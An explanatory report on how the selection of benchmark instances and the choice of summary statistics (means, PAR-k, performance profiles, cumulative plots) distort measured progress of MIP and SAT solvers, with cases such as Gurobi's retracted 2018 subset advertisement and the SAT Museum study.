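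MIPLIB 2017 covers many kinds of problems but does not reflect how often people solve each kind. Gleixner and colleagues say they did not want the mix of submissions to determine the mix in the library, and they warn against using average performance on the set to choose a solver for a particular application. A speedup on MIPLIB 2017 is an average over a deliberately varied collection, and the speedup on a typical customer's problems could be higher or lower.

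The committee ran eight solvers on every submission with a four-hour limit to find instances suitable for timing. This took almost 40 years of processor time. An instance was suitable only if at least one solver finished it and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. The first condition ruled out 1,958 instances as too hard, and the second ruled out 741 as too easy. Other conditions excluded instances with unreliable arithmetic or features that some solvers did not support.

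These conditions refer to the solvers of 2017, so their effect depends on which solvers a researcher compares. For a comparison between 2001 and 2020, removing the instances that were easy in 2017 lowers the speedup, because it discards many on which solvers had already made great progress. Requiring that some 2017 solver could finish each instance raises the speedup, because it excludes problems that solvers still could not solve. For a comparison that starts in 2017, both effects reverse, because the set favours instances that were slow for the old solver and excludes those that only later solvers could finish.

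The way instances are collected adds a similar bias. One large batch came from NEOS, a free internet service that solves optimization problems. Its users submitted more than a million MIPs between 2014 and 2016, but the batch started with only the 14,571 that were written in one popular modelling language and took more than five minutes to solve. Further filtering and sampling reduced these to 710. Koch and colleagues note that collections generally have this bias, because people seldom contribute an instance that solved quickly on the first try.

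### The 99 instances

In November 2018, Gurobi's advertising showed how much the choice of instances matters. Mittelmann had just tested CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress on the 240 instances of the forthcoming MIPLIB 2017. At the INFORMS annual conference, Gurobi advertised results on 99 of these instances as if those 99 were the official benchmark set.

| Gurobi's advantage over | 99 advertised instances | All 240 instances |
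|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | 2.69 | 1.48 |
| Xpress | 5.51 | 2.01 |

Gurobi was also the fastest of the three on the full set, but by much less. If both columns come from the same runs, we can estimate its advantage on the other 141 instances in the same way as for Mittelmann's hidden linear programs. The estimated ratios are 0.97 against CPLEX and 0.99 against Xpress, so Gurobi's whole lead came from the 99 instances it advertised. The other 141 probably include many that were easy for all three programs or that none of them finished, and the ratio stays close to 1 on such instances, so this does not prove that anyone picked the 99 because Gurobi had won on them.

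On the last day of the conference, Gurobi apologized to its competitors, to Mittelmann and to the community. In a written retraction on 7 November, the company admitted that it had selected the subset itself, had wrongly come to think the selection fair, and had presented the analysis as Mittelmann's, although he had only produced the log files. Its developers Tobias Achterberg, Zonghao Gu and Michael Winkler then wrote a paper on good benchmarking practice, which includes an example of an evaluation that seems reasonable but leads to completely wrong conclusions because it ignores their guidelines. The company did not lack expertise, since Achterberg had helped to set out the symmetric rule five years earlier and sat on the committee that chose MIPLIB 2017.

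IBM and FICO asked Mittelmann to remove CPLEX and Xpress from all his benchmarks, and he decided to leave out Gurobi too. FICO explained in December 2018 that public benchmarks were of limited value to its customers. Xpress had been removed once before, at its previous owner's request, after Mittelmann published a comparison with CPLEX in 2007. FICO then bought the program and asked him to include it again in 2010. Vendors can thus influence which programs public benchmarks include, as well as which problems.

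Many commercial licences also forbid users to publish comparisons. GAMS therefore reports only the best, average and worst results among COPT, CPLEX and Xpress on each instance. Its tables show how far the open-source solvers lag behind, but not how much any one commercial solver has improved.

### The missing successor

The next edition was due in 2024, but by November 2026 there was no sign of a release. MIPLIB accepted submissions for it until 30 November 2024 and asked contributors to label each instance with its area of application. Mittelmann has wondered whether the new edition will be "AI-proof".

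GAMS's *MIPLIB 2024 Submission Now Open* encouraged companies to contribute models by promising that solver developers would work on the instances the library included. This promise is also a reason to expect solvers to improve faster on the library's instances than on other problems.

Researchers still use the 2017 edition. *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers* (November 2026) drew 60 of that edition's 240 benchmark instances at random, then dropped one because SCIP with default settings could not finish preparing it within ten minutes. Dropping a problem because the baseline fails on it can hide a gain if the new method would have solved it.

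The 2017 set is becoming easy too. In November 2018, Gurobi solved 212 of the 240 instances within two hours. In October 2026, 212 of GAMS's 233 instances were solved within ten minutes by at least one of COPT, CPLEX and Xpress. The machines differ, and taking the best of three solvers helps, but a faster solver could add at most 21 instances to the October 2026 count.

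## How do averages and performance profiles change the answer?

Running the solvers produces hundreds of running times, which have to be summarized in a few numbers or a graph. The choice of summary can change how the solvers rank, and it can turn the same data into a 37-fold speedup or an 8,125-fold one. An example with three invented solvers and three problems shows how.

| | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
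|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Problem 2 | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Problem 3 | 100 s | 30 s | 10 s |

### Means

The arithmetic mean adds up the times and divides by the number of problems, *n*:

(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *n*.

The arithmetic mean is 40 seconds for A and 23.3 seconds for both B and C. It matters to a user who has to solve all three problems in a row, because it is proportional to the total wait. But the slowest problems largely determine it. If A solved problems 1 and 2 instantly, its mean would fall only from 40 to 33.3 seconds.

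The geometric mean multiplies the times and takes the *n*-th root:

(*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

The geometric mean is 21.5 seconds for A, 22.9 for B and 20.8 for C. A ranks ahead of B, although A needs 120 seconds for all three problems and B needs 70. Halving the time on one problem reduces the geometric mean by the same factor whether that problem took a minute or a day.

The geometric mean also avoids a contradiction that can arise when we take the arithmetic mean of speedups. A's times divided by C's are 1/3, 1/3 and 10, with an arithmetic mean of 3.6, so A seems to be 3.6 times slower than C. C's times divided by A's are 3, 3 and 0.1, with an arithmetic mean of 2.0, so C also seems to be slower than A. With the geometric mean, A is 1.04 times slower than C, and the result is the same whether we average the ratios or divide the two averages. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a textbook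 supplement on comparing computers, recommends the geometric mean for this reason.

However, a plain geometric mean gives a lot of weight to tiny running times. Suppose solver X needs 0.1 seconds on one problem and 1,000 on another, while Y needs 1 second and 200. X has the better geometric mean (10 seconds against 14.1), because saving 0.9 seconds on the first problem counts for more than losing 800 on the second. The shifted geometric mean reduces this effect with a constant *s*:

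[(*t*₁ + *s*) × … × (*t*ₙ + *s*)]^(1/*n*) − *s*.

With a shift of 10 seconds, X scores 91 and Y scores 38. Mittelmann uses this shift in his public tables for that reason and notes that commercial developers also use the shifted mean. FICO's *MIP Benchmarking* calls it the standard measure of performance for MIP.

The size of the shift is set by convention. With no shift the result is the geometric mean, and as the shift grows it approaches the arithmetic mean. In the three-solver example, A beats B for any shift below about 3 seconds and loses for any larger one, so the SCIP developers' one-second shift and Mittelmann's ten-second shift would give opposite rankings.

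| Summary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 40.0 s | 23.3 s | 23.3 s |
| Geometric mean | 21.5 s | 22.9 s | 20.8 s |
| Geometric mean, shifted by 1 s | 22.0 s | 22.9 s | 20.9 s |
| Geometric mean, shifted by 10 s | 25.3 s | 23.0 s | 21.7 s |
| Median | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |

C comes first or joint first on all four means but last on the median, which ignores how slow A is on problem 3.

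### Scores for unfinished runs

The simplest summary is the number of problems solved within a time limit, but this count depends on the limit chosen. With a limit of 60 seconds, A fails on problem 3 and solves two, while B and C solve three each. With a limit of 25 seconds, A and B solve two each and C solves only one.

When a solver doesn't finish in time, many studies record the time limit as its running time, which can improve its average. With a 60-second limit, A's geometric mean falls from 21.5 seconds to 18.2 because the limit cuts off its slowest run, and A becomes the fastest of the three.

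The PAR-*k* score (short for penalized average runtime) discourages this by charging *k* times the limit *T* for every unsolved problem:

PAR-*k* = (sum of the times on solved problems + *k* × *T* × number of unsolved problems) / *n*.

| Limit | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | PAR-1 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 60 s | PAR-2 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 60 s | PAR-10 | 206.7 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
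| 25 s | PAR-2 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 36.7 |

*Performance Indicator Parametrization* (2018), a set of slides from COSEAL, a research network on algorithm selection, calls the usual penalty factor of 10 rather heuristic. It suggests using a quantile such as the median instead, with a penalty only if the solver finishes too few problems for the quantile to exist.

A larger penalty makes the score depend more on failures and less on speed. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) tests three methods on 240 problems with a limit of 300 seconds. The weakest method solved 89 problems and the strongest 213. The weakest method's score was 3.6 times the strongest's under PAR-1, 4.4 times under PAR-2 and 5.3 times under PAR-10. As *k* grows, this ratio approaches 5.6, the ratio of 151 failures to 27. The ranking was the same under all three penalties, so the choice among them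 did not affect which method was best, but none of these ratios measures how much faster that method is.

In the SAT competitions, which score solvers by PAR-2 with a time limit of 5,000 seconds, the limit has affected the ranking more than the penalty. Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*, recomputed the 2023 ranking with other limits and penalties. At 5,000 seconds, the winner stayed first whatever the penalty. With the penalty fixed at 2, it stayed first only for limits above about 1,000 seconds. Below that, the original fourth-place solver ranked first.

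### From 37-fold to 8,125-fold

Koch and colleagues compared the same programs on MIPLIB 2017 throughout, and changing only the time limit changed the speedup from 37-fold to 335-fold. Penalties for unsolved instances inflate the figure much further.

| Time limit | No penalty (PAR-1) | PAR-10 | PAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The figures follow a pattern. With a one-hour limit, each tenfold increase in the penalty multiplies the result by 6.1, and with a 24-hour limit by 4.9. A geometric mean behaves in this way. If the old solvers fail on a share *u*(old) of the instances and the new ones on a share *u*(new), a penalty of *k* multiplies the ratio of their scores by

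*k*^(*u*(old) − *u*(new)).

The factors of 6.1 and 4.9 correspond to differences of about 78 and 69 percentage points in the share of failures. The 69-point difference is somewhat larger than the 62 per cent of instances that only the new solvers could finish, perhaps because the calculation left out some easy instances. The extra factor depends only on the penalty and the failures, so it would be the same whether the new solvers took a second or an hour on each instance.

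Koch and colleagues call the figure of 37 reasonable because it is close to the 50-fold speedup on instances that both sides could solve. They add that PAR-10 does not compute speedups.

FICO raised the same objection to a competitor's claims in 2018. It argued that PAR10 gives a score, not a speed factor, because it multiplies some of the times by a penalty, so nobody should use it to say how many times faster one solver is than another. FICO had an interest in the dispute, but the calculation above supports its point. The objection applies only to claims about speed, so a contest that needs a ranking can reasonably use PAR-*k* if it fixes the time limit and the penalty in advance.

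The post does not name the competitor, but its description matches Gurobi's advertisement about 99 MIPLIB instances. If the advertised factors of 2.69 and 5.51 included a tenfold penalty, they overstate Gurobi's advantage on those instances. The estimates of 0.97 and 0.99 for the other 141 instances, which assumed ordinary geometric means, would then be too low.

Gurobi's 84-fold speedup since version 1.1 also includes a tenfold penalty for failures. If the old version failed on an additional 30 per cent of the models compared with the current one, and the average is geometric, the penalty alone would contribute a factor of 2. The published figure doesn't show how much the failure rates differed.

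### What a single mean conceals

GAMS has a benchmark of how quickly solvers find good plans, and it publishes several summaries of the same runs. Lower scores are better, and a run that finds no plan scores 2. The table shows October 2026 results for three of the solvers, including ReXi, a research project that runs many copies of SCIP in parallel with different strategies.

| | cuOpt | ReXi | HiGHS |
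|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean score | 0.0666 | 0.1503 | 0.3052 |
| Shifted geometric mean score | 0.0088 | 0.0103 | 0.0447 |
| Median score | 0.0048 | 0.0058 | 0.0374 |
| Found a plan (of 233) | 232 | 223 | 217 |
| Proved a plan optimal | 86 | 113 | 128 |

ReXi's arithmetic mean score is 2.3 times cuOpt's, but its geometric mean is only 1.2 times cuOpt's. ReXi found no plan for ten instances and cuOpt found none for one. Each failure adds 2/233, or 0.0086, to the arithmetic mean, so ReXi's nine extra failures account for 0.077 of the 0.084 difference between the arithmetic means. A user who must have a plan should look at the arithmetic mean or the number of plans found, while the geometric mean describes the typical instance better. The order reverses completely in the last row, where HiGHS, which has the worst scores of the three, proved the most plans optimal.

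The mean can also favour a solver that solves fewer problems. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*, a website that recomputes Mittelmann's scores, lists results from November 2025 on 45 "slightly pathological" MIPs. HiGHS solved 53 per cent of them and a variant of SCIP solved 62 per cent, yet HiGHS had the better mean time, at 8.44 times the leader's compared with 9.69 times for the SCIP variant. HiGHS must have been enough faster on problems that both solved to outweigh its additional failures at the time limit. In Mittelmann's tables, the number of problems solved appears below the mean, so readers can notice such cases.

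Means and solved counts do not show how evenly a solver performs across instances, but graphs can. The upgrade that made a solver 30 per cent faster overall but slowed it on 40 per cent of the instances would look the same in a table of means and solved counts as one that made it 30 per cent faster on every instance.

### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré (2002), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed the graph that became the most common one in optimization. They objected that a few hard problems dominate averages, that leaving out problems on which some solver failed penalizes the most reliable solvers, and that any penalty for failure is subjective. Their method starts from the performance ratio, the time *t*(*p*, *s*) that solver *s* needs on problem *p* divided by the best time of any solver in the comparison:

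*r*(*p*, *s*) = *t*(*p*, *s*) / min over all solvers *s*′ of *t*(*p*, *s*′).

A ratio of 1 means that the solver was the fastest on that problem. A solver that fails gets a ratio larger than any real one. The performance profile of solver *s* is the share of problems on which its ratio is at most τ:

ρₛ(τ) = (number of problems with *r*(*p*, *s*) ≤ τ) / (number of problems).

In the three-solver example, A has ratios of 1, 1 and 10; B has 2, 2 and 3; and C has 3, 3 and 1. Each solver's profile at τ is found by counting how many of its ratios are at most τ.

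| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| 10 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

On the graph, τ increases from left to right and each solver has a rising curve. The left end, ρ(1), is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest. Here A was fastest on two problems, C on one and B on none. At the right end, each curve levels off at the share of problems the solver solved at all. In between, a higher curve means the solver is more often within a factor of τ of the fastest time.

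Dolan and Moré's first case study shows why one number may not be enough. They ran four nonlinear optimization programs on a set of control and estimation problems. LOQO was the fastest on 61 per cent of them. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70 per cent of the problems within four times the best time for that problem. But SNOPT eventually solved more than 90 per cent, so a user who cared most about getting an answer would have chosen SNOPT.

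Performance profiles need no penalty for unsolved problems, and a single problem has little influence on them. If every solver's time on one of 200 problems changed, no curve would move by more than 1/200 at any point. Changing the set of solvers can move the curves much more.

### How removing a solver reverses the ranking

In the table above, B beats C by 2/3 to 1/3 at τ = 2. Removing A from the comparison makes B the fastest on problems 1 and 2, and C's ratio on those problems falls from 3 to 1.5.

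| τ | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

With A removed, C beats B at τ = 2 by 3/3 to 2/3, although neither solver's times have changed. At τ = 1 the ranking flips the other way, from C ahead to B ahead. The geometric means are still 22.9 seconds for B and 20.8 for C, because a solver's mean does not depend on which other solvers are included.

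Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, found this effect in their timings of programs on 207 least-squares problems, which involve fitting a linear model to data as closely as possible. In a profile of three solvers, ma97 was the fastest on 59 per cent of the problems and diag on 34 per cent. The third solver, mi35, had a curve below the other two for every factor up to 5, so a reader would have taken it for the worst. When they removed ma97 and redrew the graph, mi35 was ahead of diag for every factor up to 10.

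The percentages explain most of the reversal. Since mi35 won only about 7 per cent of the problems in the first graph but came out ahead of diag in the second, it must have beaten diag on roughly 70 per cent or more of the problems that ma97 had won. The first graph couldn't show this, because it compares every solver only with the winner. A user without access to ma97 would have picked the wrong replacement. (This user might also have valued reliability, since ma97 failed on 22 problems while mi35 and diag each failed on 5.)

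Gould and Scott suggest drawing a series of profiles, removing the leading solver each time until two remain. In their data, this also moved another solver up the ranking. *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software* (2018) proposes combining the successive profiles in one graph. Mittelmann rejects profiles for the same reason, pointing out that a fair comparison of *N* programs would need *N* − 1 graphs. He says on his website that he uses the shifted geometric mean instead.

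*Absolute Ranking* (2024) describes this problem for any benchmarking method, not only profiles, in which the order of two algorithms can depend on whether a third is included. Another voting paradox can arise when solvers are compared in pairs by the number of problems each wins. Suppose A, B and C need 10, 20 and 30 seconds on one problem, 20, 30 and 10 on a second, and 30, 10 and 20 on a third. Then A beats B on two problems, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no overall winner. All three solvers have a geometric mean of 18.2 seconds. *Metaheuristic optimization of power and energy systems* (2020) credits the analysis of such cycles in benchmarking to Liu and co-workers.

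### Why profiles cannot track progress

Suppose the first three releases of a solver take 40, 20 and 10 seconds on every problem. In a performance profile of the first two, release 2 is the fastest on every problem, so its curve is at 100 per cent throughout. If release 3 is added, release 2's curve falls to zero for every τ below 2. Release 2's times are the same, but its profile has changed because the comparison now includes a faster release.

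The best solver of its time has a curve near the top of its performance profile, whether it is twice or a thousand times as fast as the best solver of ten years before. So nobody can measure progress by comparing a 2010 profile with a 2020 one, even if both use the same instances and machine. Geometric means from the two years could be compared directly under those conditions. Dolan and Moré's case study on linear programming, which used timings Mittelmann had published in 2000, included versions 2.11 and 2.14 of the solver BPMPD. If 2.14 had come out a year later, and so been left out, the curve for 2.11 would have been different.

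In a performance profile of two versions, if the new version is never slower, the old version's curve at τ is the share of problems on which the speedup was at most τ. The graph then shows whether a 10-fold average comes from a 10-fold gain everywhere or from huge gains on a few problems. But it describes only that pair, and profiles of successive releases can't be multiplied together the way geometric mean speedups on a fixed set of instances can. The same limit applies to AlgoPerf, a competition for neural-network training methods that also scores its entries with performance profiles.

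### Cumulative plots

SAT researchers mostly use a simpler graph, called a cumulative plot or cactus plot, which shows how many problems each solver finishes within a given time. It uses actual running times instead of ratios to the best solver, so adding or removing a solver does not change the other solvers' curves. It also requires no assumption about how long unsolved problems would have taken.

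Cumulative plots can be used to compare programs from different decades, provided that they all run on the same machine and problems. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues collect historical SAT solvers and adapt their source code to modern compilers for this purpose. In slides on the project, Biere (2023) plots solvers from 1992 to 2022 in a single graph, all run on the 2022 competition problems.

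On such a graph, the vertical gap between two curves shows how many more problems one solver finishes in the same time, and the horizontal gap shows how much less time it needs to finish the same number. The old MIP solvers that Koch and colleagues tested finished only 14 more instances when the time limit rose from 2 hours to 24. When a curve is this flat, a small vertical gain corresponds to a very large horizontal one, so the same progress can look very different depending on which gap is measured.

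The horizontal gap is also not a true speedup, because the solvers may have finished different problems. In the three-solver example, B and C both finish their third problem after 30 seconds, but that is problem 3 for B and problem 1 or 2 for C. Brain and Davenport give this warning in their instructions for the plot in *Benchmarking Solvers, SAT-style*. Their version sorts each solver's times from shortest to longest and adds them up, so the horizontal axis shows the total time a solver needs for its *k* fastest problems. Solver A would finish one problem after 10 seconds, two after 20 and three after 120.

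Cumulative plots can show whether a ranking depends on the scoring rule. Graham and colleagues explain that if one solver's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first solver does at least as well under any score that averages over problems and never improves when a solver takes longer. PAR-*k* is such a score, whatever the penalty and time limit. If the curves cross, some of these scores favour one solver and some the other. In the three-solver example every pair of curves crosses, which is why the summaries disagreed so much.

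Among strong solvers, one solver's curve rarely lies above another's throughout. In the 2023 SAT Competition, the winner's curve did so against only two rivals, the solvers that came 8th and 16th. It was also above the 21st-placed solver's curve at all times beyond about ten seconds. If a new solver's curve lay above its predecessor's throughout, that would prove progress on those problems under any reasonable score, though the size of the progress would still depend on the score.

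### Data profiles and newer proposals

Running time is not always the main cost. In derivative-free optimization, a program searches for the best settings of something it can only test, such as a simulation that takes an hour per run. Moré and Wild (2008), in *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms*, introduced data profiles for comparing solvers on a limited budget of such tests. *Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization Methods and Software* (2022) gives the definition as

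*d*ₛ(α) = share of problems with *t*(*p*, *s*) / (*n*ₚ + 1) ≤ α,

where *t*(*p*, *s*) is now the number of tests that the solver needs and *n*ₚ is the number of variables in the problem. Dividing by *n*ₚ + 1 makes small and large problems comparable, since that many tests are enough for a rough estimate of the slope in every direction. A solver that needs 30 tests on a problem with two variables has used 10 units of its budget.

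A data profile is therefore a cumulative plot with a rescaled horizontal axis. It avoids most of the rank reversal, but only "to some extent", according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*. Some reversal remains partly because researchers often count a problem as solved when a solver's answer is close enough to the best one found by any solver in the comparison. Adding a solver that finds a better answer can then turn another solver's success into a failure.

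The same paper proposes quality profiles, which compare the answers and ignore the time. They suit solvers that stop at different answers, as programs for nonlinear problems often do. A solver's curve at τ is the share of problems on which

*f*(solver) − *f*(best) ≤ τ × [*f*(start) − *f*(best)],

where *f* is the cost of the solver's final answer, of the best answer that any solver found, or of the common starting point. If the starting cost is 200, the best answer costs 100 and the solver's costs 110, the problem counts for every τ from 0.1 upwards. But if another solver joins and finds an answer for 90, the threshold rises to 20/110, or 0.18. The paper's authors, Fasano, Piermarini and Roma, acknowledge that their first check for ranking paradoxes gave mixed results, depending on the reference value.

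Many researchers present several summaries together. *Polynomial iteration complexity of a path-following smoothing Newton method for symmetric cone* (2026), which introduces a solver for a class of problems that includes linear programs, reports both performance profiles and shifted geometric means. OptiProfiler, a benchmarking tool by Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026), draws performance profiles, data profiles and log-ratio profiles, which plot the ratio of two solvers' results on each problem. Such tools make it easier to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of graph. They also make it easy to tune a solver automatically against a profile, and Fasano and colleagues repeat a warning that this can lead to overfitting.

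## Do the SAT competitions avoid the problem by changing the test every year?

The SAT competitions come closer than any MIP benchmark to testing solvers on problems that their developers have not seen. The organizers replace most of the instances every year, whereas the MIPLIB benchmark set has stayed the same since 2017. Replacing instances stops developers from tuning to the exact ones they will face, but they can still tune to kinds of problems that return each year. Because the test keeps changing, its results alone can't show how much solvers have improved.

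### How a competition works

After three contests in the 1990s, Laurent Simon and Daniel Le Berre started the regular series in 2002, and it has run in some form in most years since. SAT Competition (2026) issued its latest call for solvers and instances on 17 March. Teams had until 19 April to register and submit new instances, and until 26 April to submit their solvers. The organizers then run all the solvers on identical computers. Under the 2026 rules on SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, each solver in the main track gets 5,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory per instance. The organizers rank the solvers by PAR-2, which counts each unsolved instance as 10,000 seconds.

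Solvers in the main track must provide a satisfying assignment or a proof for each answer, which a separate program checks. A single wrong answer disqualifies the solver. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* also requires teams to publish their source code, limits each person to four solvers in the main track, and bans "pure portfolios", which combine core solvers from different groups.

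Open code makes it hard to hide a table of known answers inside a program. In 2024, closed-source programs could enter only a separate No-Limits track. According to that year's edition of SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the organizers tested these programs only on newly submitted instances, because they could look up the answers to old ones.

The test set is secret only until the competition ends. SAT Competition (2025) put that year's solvers and instances online on 25 August, eleven days after announcing the results, so developers can use each year's test set to prepare for the next competition.

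### How many of the instances are new

Biere and colleagues write that in recent years at least 75 per cent of the instances were new and no more than 14 out of 400 came from the same research group. According to the organizers' slides, the limit was 20 instances per participant in both 2024 and 2025. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) and *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) also give the make-up of the main track.

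| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances submitted that year | 195 | 184 |
| Instances submitted earlier but never used | 105 | 116 |
| Instances from the 2022 Anniversary Track | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 400 |
| Solved by the winner | 306 | 327 |

The 75 per cent therefore counts every instance that no earlier competition had used. Only 49 per cent of the 2024 instances and 46 per cent of the 2025 instances were submitted in the year of the competition. Entrants may have known some of the older ones if the people who submitted them had published them elsewhere.

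The Anniversary Track reused problems from past competitions, so developers could have practised on the last 100 instances. These were only a quarter of the 400, which limits how much tuning can help. If tuning made a solver twice as fast on those 100 and did nothing for the other 300, its geometric mean time on all 400 would fall by only 16 per cent. On a library that never changes, the same tuning would apply to every instance and halve the average.

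Because the test changes every year, results from different years are not comparable. The winner solved 306 instances in 2024 and 327 in 2025. SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe that entered the competition's parallel tracks, reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the 2026 winner, satsuma-iter+kissat, solved 276. The drop in 2026 came from different instances and computers, not worse solvers. In 2025, for example, the competition moved from machines with 128 GB of memory to a cluster with 30 GB, where several runs crashed.

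In March 2026, before anyone had submitted a solver, the organizers published the script that would assemble the test set, along with the previous year's submissions so that people could try the script. This prevented anyone from choosing a favourable subset of instances after seeing the results, as Gurobi did with its 99 MIPLIB instances.

### Problems supplied by the competitors

Many of the new instances come from the competitors. According to SAT Competition's *Benchmarks* page for 2026, each team in the main track must submit 20 instances that no previous competition has used. At least ten must be neither too easy nor too hard. An instance is too easy if MiniSat, a small and influential solver from 2003, solves it within a minute. It is too hard if the team's own solver can't solve it within an hour.

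This rule brings in problems that the other teams have not seen, but it also gives every team a reason to submit problems that suit its own solver. Suppose a solver solves each of its team's 20 instances within an hour and its closest rival solves none. These instances alone make the rival's score worse by at least 20 × (10,000 − 3,600) / 400 = 320 seconds. In 2025, the gap between first and second place was 159 seconds. The advantage is normally much smaller, because all teams can do the same and a good rival will solve many of the 20.

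Teams could also submit disguised copies of a problem. In 2024 the organizers announced that they would no longer accept isomorphic instances, such as copies of a formula with its variables renamed, and promised a program to detect them.

The limits on difficulty can also distort comparisons between old and new solvers. As with the MIP instances, dropping problems that an old solver solved quickly makes newer solvers look better. The MiniSat rule does this to part of each year's submissions. But selection has not always favoured newer solvers. SAT-Race (2006), a smaller contest in the same series, kept only instances that at least one of the previous year's ten best solvers could solve, which excluded any problem that only the new entrants could have solved.

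Laurent Simon raised a general version of this objection at a workshop. He argued that the way recent competitions select instances might favour newer solvers, and that these solvers' advantage might not appear on an older set such as the 2011 one.

### Thirty years of winners on one machine

The objection matters because SAT researchers disagree about whether their solvers have improved much. Biere and colleagues wrote *The SAT Museum* in reply to the claim that there has been no major performance breakthrough "in close to two decades". They attribute the claim to Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva, who developed the solver GRASP in the 1990s. GRASP introduced the now standard method of learning a clause from each contradiction.

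For the museum, Biere and colleagues gathered 24 solvers, including the winner of the first competition in 1992, GRASP from 1997, and most competition winners from 2002 to 2022. Many download links no longer worked, and some of the original developers had to search their old computers for the code. The team fixed bugs that had caused wrong answers. It also changed the 1992 winner's input parser, which could not handle more than 1,000 variables.

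They then ran every solver on computers from 2016, with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, on six past competition sets. The sets contained 100 instances from 2002, 300 from 2011, and 400 from each year from 2019 to 2022.

Recent solvers solved more instances than older ones on all six sets. Progress was slow in most years, with a jump every three to five. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify the formula before searching. Another came in 2016 on the older sets and in 2019 on the 2021 and 2022 sets. Biere and colleagues attribute this later jump to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts from a complete assignment and repairs it. They present the results as cumulative plots and do not convert them into a speedup factor.

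Newer solvers do not always rank above older ones. On the 2002 problems, the 2019 winner ranks first, ahead of the winners from 2020, 2021 and 2022, and a solver from 2013 ranks above the winners of 2014, 2016 and 2018. The rules of the test matter as well as the instances. The 2016 winner, for example, changes its strategy after 2,500 seconds, exactly half the competition's time limit. On the 2002 problems it then solves many instances within a short time, while on later sets the change makes little difference. Because the switching time is fixed, the solver also behaves differently on a faster or slower computer.

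Biere and colleagues give two warnings about their own study. They all have a stake in the SAT competitions as entrants or organizers, so evidence of steady progress serves their interests. Developers also train their solvers on past competition problems. The 2022 winner builds on the 2021 winner, but only the 2022 winner's developers could use the 2021 problems to improve their solver.

Their results allow a small test of how much this matters. The 2022 winner did better than the 2021 winner on the 2021 problems, which were already known, but the 2021 winner is listed first on the 2022 problems, which neither team had seen. The two solvers are so similar that luck could explain the reversal, and the 2022 winner did win the actual competition, on different computers. Still, a year's gain can evidently be small enough for tuning to account for all of it.

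Gains over longer periods are much harder to explain away. The winners of 2022, 2021 and 2020 took the top three places, in that order, on the 2011 problems, and Biere and colleagues regard this as refuting Simon's objection. The result does answer the point about selection, since nobody in 2011 could have chosen instances to suit a solver from 2022, but the newer solvers may still have been tuned to the 2011 set, because their developers had years to practise on it.

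The 2022 problems have the opposite bias. None of the 24 solvers can have been tuned to the new instances among them, but the organizers chose these instances when modern solvers already existed. The newer solvers lead on both sets, which suggests that neither bias alone explains their lead. The 2002 problems add to this evidence because they predate modern solvers and Biere and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone still trains on them.

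### New solvers on an old computer

Fichte and colleagues tried to compare the progress of SAT solvers with the progress of hardware. In their *Time Leap Challenge*, Team SW consisted of solvers from 2016 and 2019 running on a 467 MHz Pentium III computer from 1999, and Team HW consisted of solvers from 2003 running on a computer from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 instances. The table also includes runs of the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one. Team SW's results are the last three in the 1999 column, and Team HW's are the first three in the 2019 column.

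| Solver | Released | Solved on 1999 computer | Solved on 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusat | 2003 | 38 | 71 |
| siege_v3 | 2003 | 43 | 96 |
| Forklift | 2003 | 43 | 105 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 105 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 100 | 184 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 72 | 187 |

Team SW solved 92 instances on average and Team HW 91, and the best solver on each team solved 105. Forklift solved 43 instances on the old computer. Moving it to the new computer helped exactly as much as replacing it with Glucose on the old one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

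We can turn this into a very rough speedup. Koch and colleagues measured a hardware speedup of about 20, starting from a Pentium III with almost twice the clock speed of this one. If the hardware speedup here was between 20 and 40, and the newer solvers gave the same speedup, then SAT software doubled in speed about every two and a half to four years between 2003 and 2019. Some AI forecasters assume a shorter doubling time of one to two years for such fields. The estimate ignores differences between the sets of instances that the two teams solved, and a SAT solver may benefit less from a modern processor than the program that Koch and colleagues timed.

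The choice of instances probably favoured the software. The set draws on the 2009 and 2012 SAT competitions, so nobody could have tuned the 2003 solvers to it, whereas Fichte and colleagues mention that researchers had widely used it for tuning. They picked it because very old problems were too easy for new solvers, while many recent ones were too large to run on the 1999 computer. Leaving out large problems also helped Team SW, because the old machine would have run out of memory on some of them.

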